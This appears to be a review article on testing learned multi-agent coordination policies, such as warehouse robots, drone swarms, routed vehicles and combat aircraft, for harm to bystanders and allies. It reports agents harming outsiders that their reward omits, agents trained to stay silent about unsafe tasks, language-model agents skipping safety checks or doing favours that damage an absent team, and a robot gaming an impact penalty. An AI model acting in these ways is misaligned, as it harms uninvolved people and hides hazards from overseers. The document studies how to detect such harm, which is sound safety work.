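# Testing learned multi-agent coordination policies for harm to bystanders and allied forces

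## What is a learned coordination policy, and who are the non-target parties?

A learned coordination policy is a rule for acting as part of a group, produced by training rather than written by a programmer. The group may consist of drones, warehouse robots, vehicles or programs. Each member is an *agent* that observes some of its surroundings and acts on them. Its *policy*, now usually a neural network, turns those observations into actions. Engineers mostly obtain such policies through multi-agent reinforcement learning. The agents try out actions together, generally in a simulator, and each step is scored with a number called the *reward*. An algorithm adjusts the policies to increase the total reward.

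A local reward scores each agent on its own performance, which may conflict with the group's goal. A shared reward gives every agent the same score. As Gross, Betten and Spieker (2026) point out in *Testing for Coordination Failures in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, this promotes coordination but makes it hard to tell which agent earned the score. Neither type of reward normally includes a term for anyone outside the team, so a team can score well while harming bystanders or allied forces.

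Learned coordination policies are already moving out of the laboratory. In 2025, Amazon announced that it had deployed its millionth warehouse robot and that a learned model, DeepFleet, would coordinate the fleet and improve its travel time by 10%. In *Probabilistic Energy Modeling Unifies Versatile Swarm Control* (2026), Zhou, Zhu and colleagues flew up to 16 real quadrotors with a learned policy, in settings ranging from indoor gates to woodland without GPS.

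### The formal model of a team

Researchers usually write the cooperative problem as a decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. Amato (2024), in *An Introduction to Centralized Training for Decentralized Execution*, builds it from these parts:

- a set of n agents;
- a set S of states, each a full description of the world at one moment, with probabilities for the starting state;
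- a set of actions for each agent, where one choice by every agent at the same step makes up a *joint action* a = (a₁, …, aₙ);
- a transition function T(s, a, s′), the probability that joint action a in state s leads to state s′;
- a joint reward R(s, a), one number for the whole team;
- a set of observations for each agent, and a function O that gives the probability of each combination of observations;
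- a horizon H, the number of steps, or a discount factor γ that makes later rewards count for less.

At every step the agents act simultaneously, each based on the history of its own observations. Their individual policies together form a *joint policy*, and training searches for the joint policy with the highest expected sum of γᵗR(sₜ, aₜ) over time. The team's actions change the state through the transition function T, but those changes affect the score only through the reward function R. A feature of the state that R does not depend on can therefore get worse repeatedly without changing the score.

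In the warehouse benchmark from *Shared Experience Actor-Critic for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2020), a simulated robot can turn left, turn right, move forward, or load and unload a shelf. It observes the 3×3 square around itself, including any robots and shelves there, and earns a reward of 1 for bringing a requested shelf to a goal location. According to the paper, humans in real warehouses of this type handle the contents of the shelves at workstations. The simulation has no humans, so no test inside it could show harm to one. *Benchmarking Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Cooperative Tasks* (2020) uses the same reward, and *JaxRobotarium* (2025), which takes the warehouse task to physical robots, also rewards only completed drop-offs.

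Nobody solves such problems by checking every candidate policy, because there are too many. An agent with |A| actions and |O| observations has |A| to the power |O|ᴴ deterministic policies over H steps. Four actions, two observations and three steps already give 4⁸ = 65,536 policies for one agent and about 4.3 billion for a pair. Training samples this space and produces a policy that scored well in the situations it met. People have to find out afterwards how it behaves in other situations.

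### Centralised and decentralised training

Amato classifies the methods by what information each agent has during training and execution. Under centralised training and execution, each agent's action can depend on what all of them observe, so in effect one controller runs the team. This assumes fast, reliable communication, and it scales badly because ten robots with four actions each have just over a million joint actions at every step. Under decentralised training and execution, each agent learns separately and treats the others as part of its environment. The most common arrangement combines centralised training with decentralised execution. During training, the algorithm can use anything the simulator provides, including the true state and the other agents' policies, but afterwards each agent acts only on its own observations.

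Researchers do not use the word "centralised" consistently. Gross and colleagues call training centralised when all the agents share a single network, which each agent runs on its own observations. A tester who finds the word in a developer's documents should ask which sense the developer meant.

Training can use a simulator's record of the exact position of every person in a building, but under decentralised execution the deployed robot relies on its own sensors. If those sensors do not detect people, its policy will still produce the same action for an empty corridor and an occupied one.

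### Learned policies and hand-written swarm rules

Hand-written rules for robot groups are older than learned policies, and much of the evidence about swarms concerns these older rules. In *Flocking phase transition and threat responses in bio-inspired autonomous drone swarms*, Verdoucq, Trendafilov and colleagues (2025) flew ten drones outdoors, with each drone aligning with and moving towards a small number of influential neighbours. Unlike a trained network, this rule is readable, and an engineer can change the group's behaviour by adjusting its gains, the numbers that set how strongly a drone responds.

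But drones that follow a readable rule may still be hard to predict. When an intruder confronted the ten drones, the group turned sharply, spread out for a moment and realigned within seconds. Knowing that a flocking rule is built on alignment and attraction does not let a person at the edge of the formation predict how far it will spread.

Vega and Nowzari (2025), in *Classifying Emergence in Robot Swarms*, argue that outward behaviour does not reveal the process behind it. In their example, six agents circle in unison. The motion could come from a mechanism without feedback, from simple local reactions, or from a controller designed to hold a circle, and an observer who sees only the trajectories cannot tell which. Systems that look alike in controlled surroundings can also behave very differently when disturbed. A good safety record for a hand-written swarm is therefore weak evidence about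 a learned team that flies the same pattern.

Learned policies are attractive because they perform well. Zhou and colleagues compared theirs with rule-based and optimisation-based controllers in simulations of 10 to 100 drones among 10 to 50 obstacles. The learned policy succeeded in roughly 96 to 100% of runs, while one rule-based method's success rate fell below 10% as obstacles grew dense. The learned policy's reward has terms for tracking the target, holding speed, avoiding static obstacles, and maintaining spacing, alignment and cohesion between drones, but none for a person walking through the area. Zhou and colleagues also acknowledge that they have no formal safety guarantees for severely degraded sensing, communication or localisation.

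Some real systems combine learning with hand-designed rules. Zhou's drones, for example, choose among actions that include hand-designed damping and velocity-tracking heuristics. Other systems learn without trial and error. The models in *DeepFleet* (2025), a paper from Amazon Robotics, learned from the recorded movements of hundreds of thousands of warehouse robots.

### Non-target parties

A non-target party is anyone, or any place, that the team's operators do not intend it to affect. The most familiar kind is the *bystander*, which aviation regulators have carefully defined. EASA's *Who is an ‘uninvolved person’?*, a guidance page from the European Union's aviation safety agency, counts people as involved in a drone flight only if they have explicitly consented, have received safety instructions, and are not doing anything that would stop them from watching the drone. A notice printed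 on an event ticket is not enough. The UK Civil Aviation Authority's *GM1 Article 2(18) Definitions* equates uninvolved persons with third parties, and EASA's *Flying Drones close to people* adds animals and any crowd.

A bystander can be harmed without contact, as in EASA's example of a driver who has an accident because a low-flying drone distracts them. EASA's rules cover only drones, but their test for who counts as a bystander also works well for other robots. A warehouse worker carrying boxes, for example, would be a bystander to the robots regardless of training, because the worker's attention is on the boxes.

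*Allied forces*, such as infantry, crewed aircraft or another unit's drones, are on the same side as the team but not part of it. The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) aims to minimise failures that could lead to "unintended engagements", but a team can also hurt an ally without using force, by crowding its radio channel or blocking its way out. *Neutral parties* are nearby for their own reasons, such as a merchant ship from a country outside the conflict or a rival company's delivery drones. *Protected sites*, such as hospitals, places of worship and nature reserves, cannot move out of the way. In one simulation from *Mitigating Side Effects in Multi-Agent Systems Using Blame Assignment* (Rustagi and Saisubramanian, 2024), underwater robots carry chemical samples past coral, which they may damage when several are close to it at once.

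Sorting the non-target parties matters because people will accept different harms to different parties. *Be Considerate* (2021) trains agents to consider others' wellbeing and continued ability to act, and the designer can have them consider separate groups separately. A single figure for "harm to others" would hide the designer's choices about how to treat each group.

### A corridor, two shelves and one person

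Rustagi and Saisubramanian also describe warehouse robots that cause no problems individually but block people from a narrow corridor when several carry large shelves through it. In a simplified example with round numbers, the robots earn one point per shelf delivered. The corridor is 3 m wide, a large shelf takes up 1.2 m, and a person needs 0.8 m to get past.

One shelf leaves 3 − 1.2 = 1.8 m of free width. Even if the robot drives down the exact middle, 0.9 m remains on each side, so a single shelf never blocks the person. Two shelves side by side leave 3 − 2.4 = 0.6 m, which is too narrow for the person even if all of it is in one gap.

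The robots still complete the task. The shelves fit, the robots do not collide, both deliveries arrive, and the team scores two points, the same as it would have in single file. In the formal model, the free width is a feature of the state that T changes and R omits. The blockage is a *joint side effect*, meaning that it appears only when several agents act together, so even long tests of one robot alone would not produce it. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) describes the same pattern in AI agents generally, where interaction creates some risks that are absent when agents operate individually.

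Rustagi and Saisubramanian computed their robots' policies by planning on a known model, not by deep reinforcement learning. This does not change the arithmetic, because the blockage follows from the widths and from what the reward omits. How training can lead a team into such states is a separate question.

### What a side effect is not

A side effect is an unintended change to the world that the task reward does not count. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) give the example of a robot rewarded only for moving a box across a room. If a vase is in the way, the robot will probably knock it over, because a reward for one aspect of the environment can give no weight to all the others. They add that side effects are only a proxy for harm to other people's interests, so there is no reason to prevent a side effect that everyone likes.

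If the two robots jam and no shelf arrives, the task fails, the score drops and the developers notice. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* (Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar, 2020) acknowledges that side effects can also stop the task, but finds that those that don't are typically harder to identify at design time. The blocked corridor is a side effect that doesn't stop the task. It is also reversible and avoidable, and its severity ranges from a nuisance on an ordinary shift to a danger during a fire.

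Misidentifying a target is an error of perception. A drone that attacks an ambulance after classifying it as a military truck has carried out its task on the wrong object, and a better classifier might have prevented that. The corridor, by contrast, would be just as narrow with a perfect classifier. In deliberate misuse, the outcome is intended, as when a manager orders the robots to block an exit. Saisubramanian and colleagues also exclude malicious attacks on the system from their account. A real accident can involve several of these at once, and investigators may disagree about which came first.

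### Testing, verification and validation

In Gross and colleagues' method, a test case is a starting state from which the trained team runs for one episode. A case fails if the total reward falls below a threshold that they derive from the team's usual scores. The blocked corridor passes by this criterion because two points is a good result. Gross and colleagues say that testers can substitute other failure criteria, and testers will need to do so to detect harm to outsiders.

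Verification means checking the system against a written specification by proof, analysis or tests. The corridor team could satisfy the specification "no robot touches a person" in every possible run and still trap the worker. The same team would fail if the specification instead required a gap of at least 0.8 m to stay open whenever robots carry shelves through.

Validation means checking that the specification is right, which requires knowledge of the actual warehouse. If the workers there push carts 1 m wide, 0.8 m is too narrow. One robot can then block the way without the others, because a single shelf in the middle of the corridor leaves only 0.9 m on each side.

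## How does a team trained for one goal come to harm outsiders?

In the blocked corridor, two wide shelves and a reward that omits the worker are enough to cause harm. Training and deployment can also cause this kind of harm in other ways. Simulations of learned teams have demonstrated three: a reward that leaves outsiders out, harm that appears only when several agents act, and a shared reward that teaches agents not to stop a harmful task. Researchers have measured correlated mistakes mainly in teams of language models, not robots. Partial observation and conditions absent from training may also lead to harm, but the case for this still rests more on argument than on controlled comparisons.

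### The reward omits the outsider

Training improves whatever the reward measures. If outsiders compete with the team for road space or quiet, the team's improvement can leave them worse off. In *Impact of Collective Behaviors of Autonomous Vehicles on Urban Traffic Dynamics*, Akman, Psarou and colleagues (2025) simulated this on the road network of Csömör, a small Hungarian town. First, 1,200 simulated human drivers learned which of three routes suited them. They then replaced 377 of these drivers with autonomous vehicles, each with its own neural network for choosing routes, and later let both groups adapt to each other. They repeated the experiment with six rewards and averaged three runs of each.

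| What each vehicle's reward favours | Fleet's trips | Human drivers' trips |
|---|---|---|
| Short trips for itself | 4.57% shorter | 0.70% longer |
| Short trips for itself and the fleet | 4.28% shorter | 0.71% longer |
| Short trips for itself and everyone | 4.21% shorter | 0.66% longer |
| Short trips for itself, long trips for humans | 4.59% shorter | 0.75% longer |
| Short trips for everyone | 23.06% longer | 0.27% shorter |
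| Long trips for humans | 36.29% longer | 5.43% longer |

On the routes the researchers examined closely, the fleet gained by crowding onto the best road, and some human drivers moved to the worst one. The first two rewards do not account for human drivers, so their loss is a by-product. The average loss is small, but drivers between some origins and destinations lost time while others gained.

Adding everyone's travel time to the vehicle's own in the reward barely helped the humans. A likely reason is that one vehicle barely changes the average, so the extra term carries little information about its own choice. *Autonomous vehicles need social awareness to find optima in multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Psarou and Gaweł, 2025) used a more informative signal, the marginal cost, which is the travel time that one vehicle's route choice adds to the whole system. Training became faster and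 more reliable, and both the system and the individual vehicles did better. The two experiments differ in more than the reward, so the comparison is only suggestive.

A designer who does include outsiders must also decide how much they count. In *A Reinforcement Learning Approach to Quiet and Safe UAM Traffic Management*, Murthy, Clarke and colleagues (2025) trained a policy for 136 simulated aircraft over South Austin. Training gave a weight of ρ to reducing noise and 1 − ρ to keeping the aircraft at different altitudes. When ρ was low, the aircraft spread over five altitudes and residents heard more noise. When ρ was 0.7 or higher, every aircraft flew at the highest altitude, so residents heard less noise but aircraft came within 150 m of each other more often.

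In *Enhancing Aerial Combat Tactics through Hierarchical Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Selmonaj, Szehr and colleagues (2025) trained simulated fighter aircraft with a reward of 1 to 2 points for destroying an opponent and a penalty of 2 for destroying a friendly aircraft. An aircraft that destroys two opponents and one friend can therefore still finish with a positive score. When the researchers penalised the victim as well as the shooter, friendly fire fell but draws increased. They kept the original reward because they judged that accepting some risk of friendly fire improved combat performance. The penalty covered only teammates, so destroying an allied aircraft from outside the team would have carried no penalty unless the designers added one.

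Penalties of this kind also reduce harm by software agents, but don't eliminate it. In *The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026), language-model agents do each other favours that can damage the work of an absent team. Among favours designed as traps, a penalty cut the share that harmed the absent team from 43.9% to 24.1%. Agents also granted fewer favours, down from 77.5% to 70.5%.

An agent whose goal leaves out bystanders can harm them even when it isn't part of a team. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) describes a simulated assistant that reduces a bystander's control over their surroundings by helping someone else. Testing one agent could reveal this kind of harm.

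### The harm appears only when several agents act

Some harm becomes significant only when enough agents contribute to it. In *Autonomous Vehicles Using Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Routing Decisions*, Psarou, Akman and colleagues (2025) simulated 22 drivers who choose every day between a short road and a longer one that has priority where the two meet. When all the human drivers had settled on the short road, trips averaged 53.1 seconds. The researchers then replaced one driver with an autonomous vehicle that learned which road to take. With every algorithm they tried, the vehicle learned to take the same road as the humans, who were barely affected.

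With ten learning vehicles, the average trip time of the remaining human drivers depended on the algorithm. It was between 66.2 and 71.5 seconds under five of the seven algorithms, and 55.9 and 51.2 seconds under the other two, both versions of a widely used training method called proximal policy optimisation (PPO). Some algorithms began to fail with only three to five vehicles, so methods that are harmful in a small fleet would have passed a trial with a single car.

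The size of the effect is uncertain. The 53.1-second baseline includes the ten drivers the vehicles replaced, and when the experiment started with everyone on the longer road, the remaining humans' trips did not lengthen. Where the humans did lose time, the vehicles were also slow because their training had not settled, so a developer who watched only the fleet's reward would have noticed a problem. The problem in the corridor is harder to notice because the score stays perfect.

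There is less evidence from physical robots. Rustagi and Saisubramanian ran two wheeled robots with policies planned without regard to side effects, and about 40% of the recorded states were marked as harmful. But the penalty applied when either robot was in a marked state, so the trial does not separate harm that requires both robots from harm that one can cause alone.

Manheim (2018) described the underlying idea earlier, in *Multiparty Dynamics and Failure Modes for Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence*. In what the paper calls "accidental steering", several agents together push a system past a threshold that none of them could cross alone. Each agent i can shift the system by αᵢ, which is less than the threshold a, but the sum of these shifts is greater than a. The same inequality holds for the two shelves in the corridor. Manheim's classes of failure, which also include coordination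 failures and input spoofing, concern agents that damage their own goals rather than agents that harm outsiders.

### Agents that share one network make the same mistake together

Developers often train one network for many agents because it learns from all their experience at once. In Selmonaj's work, aircraft of the same type share policies, and sharing outperformed separate networks in evaluation. But every copy of a network has the same blind spots. If one robot does not respond to a person crouching behind a shelf, the next robot with the same network can't be relied on to respond either.

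A simple model shows how much this can matter. *Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy* (2026) assumes that agents act as one with probability ρ and otherwise err independently. (This ρ is a correlation, unrelated to the noise weight above.) If each of n agents errs with probability ε, the chance that all of them err at once is

ρε + (1 − ρ)εⁿ.

If three robots each fail to detect a person 1% of the time and their errors are independent, all three fail together once in a million encounters. If the correlation between their errors, ρ, is 0.1, that rises to about once in a thousand. *An Outlook on the Opportunities and Challenges of Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2025) points out that as ρ approaches 1, the group behaves like a single agent, and adding members no longer makes it more robust.

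Measurements show that language-model agents working in a team can make the same errors. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) cites a three-agent triage system whose joint error rate was 3.53 times what independent errors would produce, and 57.2% of the system's errors occurred while the agents agreed. *Homogenization in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) also reports correlated errors in teams of agents, and the remedies it tests did not eliminate them. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) argues that such shared failures could extend across separate products if many of them run on a few similar models. Two allied forces might then make the same errors even if they buy from different suppliers.

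The evidence for vehicles is indirect. All of Murthy's aircraft ran on one shared network, and with a high noise weight they all chose the same altitude. But the reward alone might have pushed separate networks to that altitude too. To tell these causes apart, researchers would have to train the same fleet once with a shared network and once with separate networks, then compare how often the aircraft err at the same moment.

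Agents that share a network can still choose different actions. Their observations may differ, and the network usually outputs probabilities, so two agents with the same observation can also act differently if each draws its action separately.

### Each agent observes only part of the scene

A team's combined behaviour can affect outsiders, but each agent acts on its own narrow view. Each of Akman's vehicles observes only the route choices of traffic that had the same origin and destination and left in the previous five minutes. Their roads cross roads from elsewhere at junctions, so a vehicle can delay drivers it never observes.

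Aircraft noise has the same structure. Murthy's reward scores each aircraft on its own noise, but a resident hears the total, which in decibels is

10 log₁₀(Σ 10^(Nᵢ/10)),

where Nᵢ is the noise from aircraft i. Ten equally loud aircraft are therefore 10 decibels louder than one. An aircraft observes its own altitude and the positions and recent actions of others within 2.5 km. It has no measure of the noise on the ground, or of how quiet the district is without aircraft.

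In Selmonaj's simulation, an attacking aircraft observes only the nearest opponent and the nearest friendly aircraft. In a five-against-five battle, it doesn't observe the other three friendly aircraft, any of which could be in its line of fire. A second policy, the commander, chooses whether each aircraft attacks or escapes. The commander observes two friendly aircraft, but its reward doesn't include the friendly-fire penalty.

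These are inferences from how the systems are built. A direct test would widen the agents' observations, keep everything else fixed and measure the harm. Developers may have a reason to keep observations narrow. When Selmonaj and colleagues let the commander sense and choose among three opponents instead of two, its best version's win rate fell from 63.7% to 48.2%, perhaps because the larger problem was harder to learn.

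### The team meets conditions, sizes or partners absent from training

A policy can behave well throughout training and still cause harm when conditions change. Saisubramanian and colleagues list such changes among the causes of side effects, giving the example of a robot vacuum cleaner that caught the hair of a woman sleeping on the floor, a problem that emerged only after the product reached Asia. A team of agents faces the same problem, and its size and partners can also change.

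Outsiders react to the team, and their reactions change the conditions it operates in. Psarou and colleagues repeated their experiment with human drivers who had a 10% chance of switching roads. Under the two PPO methods, which had caused little harm before, the humans' average trip rose from 55.9 to 74.1 seconds and from 51.2 to 78.0. Under the other five algorithms, it changed by about five seconds or less, in either direction. A tester who simulated only people who never react would have recorded the 51.2 seconds and approved the method with the worst outcome. Because the vehicles trained alongside these adapting drivers, the experiment does not show what happens when a finished policy is first used among them.

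Selmonaj and colleagues trained their attack policy in two-against-two battles and tested it with up to five on each side. It won slightly more often in the larger battles, which is good evidence that the skill carries over, but the number of wins does not show whether friendly fire increased. Murthy and colleagues tested their policy in the scenario they had trained it on, so their results do not show how it would handle a different city or a busier day.

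The risk to unfamiliar partners is supported more by argument than by the evidence considered here. *An Axiomatic Framework for Reinforcement Learning in Open Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) warns that agents trained to coordinate with newcomers may coordinate in unintended ways with human users or older systems, especially if those do not cooperate as the training assumed. An allied unit with older drones would be an example.

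### A shared reward discourages any agent from stopping the task

If one robot stops to let the worker out of the corridor, the delivery is late and every robot loses reward, including the one that stopped. Casheekar and Tangirala (2026) studied this incentive with small neural networks in *Learning to Report Unsafe Tasks in a Multi-Agent Game*. In their game, several agents witness each task, and any of them can stop it by reporting it. The team earns the task's benefit only if none of them reports it, whether or not the task is safe. After training on this reward, each agent reported in fewer than 2 of every 100,000 decisions.

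An auditor can check agents at random and fine those that stayed silent about an unsafe task. Casheekar and Tangirala show that the team may still not learn to report, even when the fines are large and reporting by everyone is clearly the best policy.

Suppose all agents share one policy and stay silent with probability p. Let B be the total benefit of the tasks, k the number of witnesses per task, and D the total expected cost of silence if everyone stays silent. If each agent makes its own random draw, a task survives only when all k draws come out silent, so the expected reward is

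J(p) = Bpᵏ − Dp.

If all the agents act on one common draw, they report or stay silent together, and the expected reward is

J(p) = (B − D)p.

The paper's example sets B = 1, D = 1.5 and k = 4:

| Probability of silence | Reward, independent draws | Reward, common draw |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.50 | −0.50 |
| 0.9 | −0.69 | −0.45 |
| 0.72 | −0.81 | −0.36 |
| 0.5 | −0.69 | −0.25 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 |

Both columns have their best value at zero silence. With independent draws, though, a silent team that begins to report a little does worse than before, because one report loses the task's benefit while the witnesses who stay silent still risk fines. Training follows the local slope, so it pushes the team back to silence from any starting point above about 0.72. A common draw removes this trap, because when one agent reports they all do, and none is fined. The trap exists whenever D is more than B but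 less than kB, so adding witnesses widens the range of D that produces it, even though more witnesses might seem to offer more protection.

The paper also derives an audit condition for teams divided into groups, each with its own shared policy. For each group, the audit adds up the benefits of the tasks its members witness, counting each task once per witness. If the group's expected loss from silence exceeds that sum, the group will learn to report whatever the others do. The audit then removes that group and all the tasks its members witness, and repeats the calculation for the remaining groups. If this removes every group, exact gradient updates lead the whole team to report. Apart from borderline cases, the condition is also necessary for a team that starts close to complete silence. It is easiest to satisfy when the witnesses of each task are in different groups.

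To test this, Casheekar and Tangirala generated 24 witness graphs, which show which agents witness which tasks. Each graph had 64 agents and 128 tasks, with four or eight witnesses per task. They trained two teams on each graph, starting from learned silence, and counted a run as a success if the team completed fewer than 1% of unsafe tasks and at least 90% of legitimate ones. When all agents used one network and the audit budget was held fixed, 0 of 48 runs succeeded with independent draws and 48 of 48 succeeded with a common draw.

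The contrast fits the theory, but a common draw also changes how the algorithm explores and how large its updates are, and the experiment does not separate these effects. The trap is also not absolute. With independent draws and eight times the audit budget, 35 of 48 runs succeeded. Nor did meeting the audit condition guarantee success. When the researchers put the witnesses of each task in separate networks, the audits met the condition on all 24 graphs, but only 9 of 48 runs succeeded. The theorem assumes exact gradients, whereas a real learner relies on samples. Early in training, most batches contained no report of an unsafe task, so they gave the learner no example of the reward for reporting one.

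A common draw would be a crude remedy in a warehouse, where some robots may be blocking a person while others do useful work. In the game, the tasks at any given moment are either all unsafe or all legitimate, so the team loses nothing by stopping together. The game's auditor also knows which situations are unsafe, whereas a real tester is often trying to find that out.

A related incentive can lead language-model agents to skip safety checks that reduce their own reward. In *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Malenfant, 2026), each agent chose between taking a small reward and accepting a penalty to discover a hazard that threatened another agent. When the penalty for checking rose from 0 to 0.40, the share of episodes in which Claude Opus 4.8 checked fell from 100% to 13.3%, and the team's success rate fell from 93.3% to zero.

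The victim in that game is a fellow agent whose safety counts towards the team's score. A bystander's safety usually does not count, so agents should have even less incentive to check on a bystander, although Malenfant did not test this. Not all models follow their incentives. In a version with scripted partners, Fable 5 made the check in 97.9% of the decisions where skipping it would have been better for its own payoff.

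## How can harm to outsiders be measured in a test?

Testers need a rule that decides whether a run counts as a failure. Software engineers call this rule a *test oracle*, and *Reusable Test Suites for Reinforcement Learning* (2025) defines it for trained policies. A test case x consists of a starting state and a key that fixes all the simulator's random events. The tester runs policy π from that start and records the trajectory τ, the full sequence of states, actions and rewards. A criterion TC then gives the trajectory 0 for a pass or 1 for a failure:

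O(x, π) = TC(exec(x, π)).

Choosing TC is the hard part. A criterion based on total reward, like Gross and colleagues', counts the blocked corridor as a pass. A collision is an obvious failure, but many harms to outsiders are matters of degree. *Learning from the Test* (2026) describes a similar problem in judging how well a learned agent does its own task: most tests are designed to find dangerous failures, and there is no clear oracle for decisions that are merely suboptimal.

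Four kinds of oracle can detect harm to outsiders. To compare them, suppose a worker can walk through the corridor in one minute when it is empty, but two robots carrying large shelves block it for five minutes, so the worker takes six.

| Oracle | A run fails if | Result in the corridor |
|---|---|---|
| Named event | the state sₜ is in a listed set F at any step t | Failure, if F includes "gap under 0.8 m while a person waits" |
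| Harm cost with a limit | Σ c(sₜ, aₜ) > d | Cost of 5 minutes, a failure if the limit d is lower |
| Comparison with a baseline | h(τ) − h(τ₀) > d, where h measures harm and τ₀ is the baseline run | 6 − 1 = 5 minutes if the robots are absent from the baseline |
| Value lost by others | Vᵢ(τ₀) − Vᵢ(τ) > dᵢ for any party i | Small on an ordinary shift, very large in a fire |

All four use only the trajectories, so they work equally well for learned policies and hand-written swarm rules.

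### Named events and harm costs

The easiest harms to check are events specified in advance, such as a collision, a blocked exit or entry to a protected zone, because each either happened or did not. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, observe that fixed constraints work well when the designer knows exactly what the agent must avoid. When the designer doesn't know this, a harmful event missing from the list can happen in every run without being recorded as a failure. A yes-or-no result also doesn't measure severity, so a gap of 0.79 m that lasts one second and a fire exit blocked for an hour both score 1.

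A harm cost c can reflect severity and duration. Testers should keep it separate from the task reward, because otherwise good performance can offset harm, as in Selmonaj's air-combat simulation. The cost function still weighs different harms against each other. If a one-minute wait is scored 1 and an injury 100, a hundred such waits count as much as one injury. Setting the limit d also requires judgement. Saisubramanian and colleagues argue that how much task performance a system should give up to avoid side effects depends on what its users will tolerate, and that this is hard to settle when the task and the side effects are measured in different units.

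Whether the limit applies to each run or to the average also matters, because an average limit of 1 allows 99 harmless runs and one run with a harm score of 100.

### What would have happened without the team?

Some of the harm in a test would have happened anyway. To isolate the team's effect, a tester can run the same test case twice with the same key, once with the team and once with a *baseline* that represents what would otherwise have happened.

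The baseline can leave the robots out or include them but keep them idle. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, note that these baselines differ because an agent can affect its surroundings just by being there. In the corridor, for example, 0.6 m is free when the two shelves are side by side.

| Baseline | Free width in the baseline | Width lost to the team |
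|---|---|---|
| Robots absent | 3 m | 2.4 m |
| Robots idle from the start, parked elsewhere | 3 m | 2.4 m |
| Robots idle from the start, parked side by side in the corridor | 0.6 m | 0 |
| Robots idle for the last step only, already side by side | 0.6 m | 0 |

Researchers developed the baseline in the last row, called *stepwise inaction*, for training rather than testing. It compares the current state with the one that would have followed if the agent had done nothing instead of its last action. Krakovna and colleagues explain its purpose with the example of a robot that is rewarded for taking a vase off a conveyor belt before it falls and breaks. If the baseline is a robot that was idle from the start, the vase breaks in the baseline, so the intact vase counts as a deviation at every later step. The robot can reduce its penalty by putting the vase back on the belt after collecting the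 reward. Stepwise inaction removes this incentive by counting the rescue only once. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) still uses stepwise inaction for that reason, and because an idle agent incurs no penalty under it.

These properties help in training but make the measure less useful in a test. With stepwise inaction, the test records a loss of corridor width only at the step when one robot pulls alongside the other, however long they stay there. Krakovna and colleagues also extend both states into the future, with the agent idle, to capture delayed effects. But Lindner and colleagues give an example where this fails too. A robot opens the front door to go shopping, and wind through the open door would break a vase. The robot incurs the penalty for the vase when it opens the door, even if it then closes the door and saves the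 vase. Similarly, the corridor robots would get the same score whether they cleared the way after ten seconds or after an hour.

Doing nothing can also be dangerous. Lindner and colleagues point out that a car whose controller does nothing on a motorway will probably crash. Compared with that crash, a team that forces another car off the road may look harmless. For a drone, "doing nothing" could mean hovering, holding its last velocity or switching off its motors, and each would give a different baseline. Lindner and colleagues consider designing safe baselines for continuously controlled systems an open problem.

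Using the starting state as the baseline avoids having to define idling, but it attributes every later change to the agent. In one of Krakovna's simulations, a customer is about to eat a dish of sushi from a conveyor belt. The starting-state baseline counts the eaten sushi as damage, so an agent trained with it learns to take the dish away.

A run without the team is usually the better comparison for measuring harm to outsiders, but testers still have to decide who does the team's work instead. Akman and colleagues compared their autonomous vehicles with the human drivers those vehicles replaced. If they had removed the 377 cars instead, the roads would have been emptier and almost any fleet would have looked harmful. Similarly, in a warehouse without robots, people might push the same wide shelves through the corridor.

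Paired runs can also diverge for reasons that have little to do with harm. Lindner and colleagues warn that in chaotic surroundings, even a routine action can lead to a very different state. A simulated shopper who steps around a robot may meet different people for the rest of the day. Comparing injuries or delays over many pairs of runs is therefore better than comparing every detail of two states.

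### Removing one robot or the whole team

To find the cause of a joint side effect, a tester might remove one robot at a time. *HANSARD* (2026), a design for investigating incidents in multi-agent AI systems, shows why this can fail. Let φ be the harmful event and S the set of agents removed. The effect of S is

v(S) = P(φ) − P(φ | S removed),

where the remaining agents are free to react to the removal. When several agents could each have caused the harm without the others, removing any one of them changes almost nothing.

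Suppose four robots block a corridor in two pairs, one pair behind the other. Removing any one robot opens its row, but the other row still blocks the corridor, so each robot has an effect of 0. Removing all four opens the corridor, so the team has an effect of 1. With only one pair, removing either robot opens the corridor, so the individual effects add up to 2, although the team's effect is still 1. The individual effects don't add up to the team's effect in either case, so a tester who wants to know whether the team caused the harm should remove the whole team.

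### How far below the baseline?

A difference from the baseline does not by itself show whether the harm is serious. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, propose a scale with two reference points. The *baseline value* V∅ is the expected value of the future if nobody deploys the agent. The *orthogonal value* V⊥ is the expected value of a future unrelated to human preferences. In the computer game Minecraft, it might be a world of randomly placed blocks, with neither the city that the player wants nor one that the player detests. Performance V is catastrophic to degree η, a number between 0 and 1, if

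V ≤ ηV⊥ + (1 − η)V∅.

In the paper's gridworld, a simulated world made of squares, the baseline value is about 7.8 and the orthogonal value is 0. An agent whose performance is 3.9 has undone half of what people had gained, so η is 0.5. Breaking a vase in a world full of valuable things would give an η close to zero.

The definition is theoretical, and Marklund and colleagues did not apply it to a trained team. It also measures value by the designer's preferences, so if the designer does not care about the people in the corridor, trapping them does not lower V. Because V is an expected value, a rare disaster can have little effect on it when most outcomes are good.

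### From the agent's own options to other people's interests

Early measures of side effects were mostly about what a single agent could still do. Krakovna and colleagues define the reachability R(x; y) as 1 if the agent is already in state y, 0 if it can never get there from state x, and something in between if getting there takes time or luck. *Relative reachability* is the average loss of reachability compared with a baseline state s′:

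d(s; s′) = (1/|S|) Σᵧ max(R(s′; y) − R(s; y), 0),

where S is the set of all states. This improved on measures that gave the same score to an agent that broke one vase and an agent that broke a hundred. *Attainable utility* replaces the states with a set 𝓡 of possible reward functions and averages the change in how well the agent could do on each:

d(s; s′) = (1/|𝓡|) Σᵣ |Vᵣ(s′) − Vᵣ(s)|.

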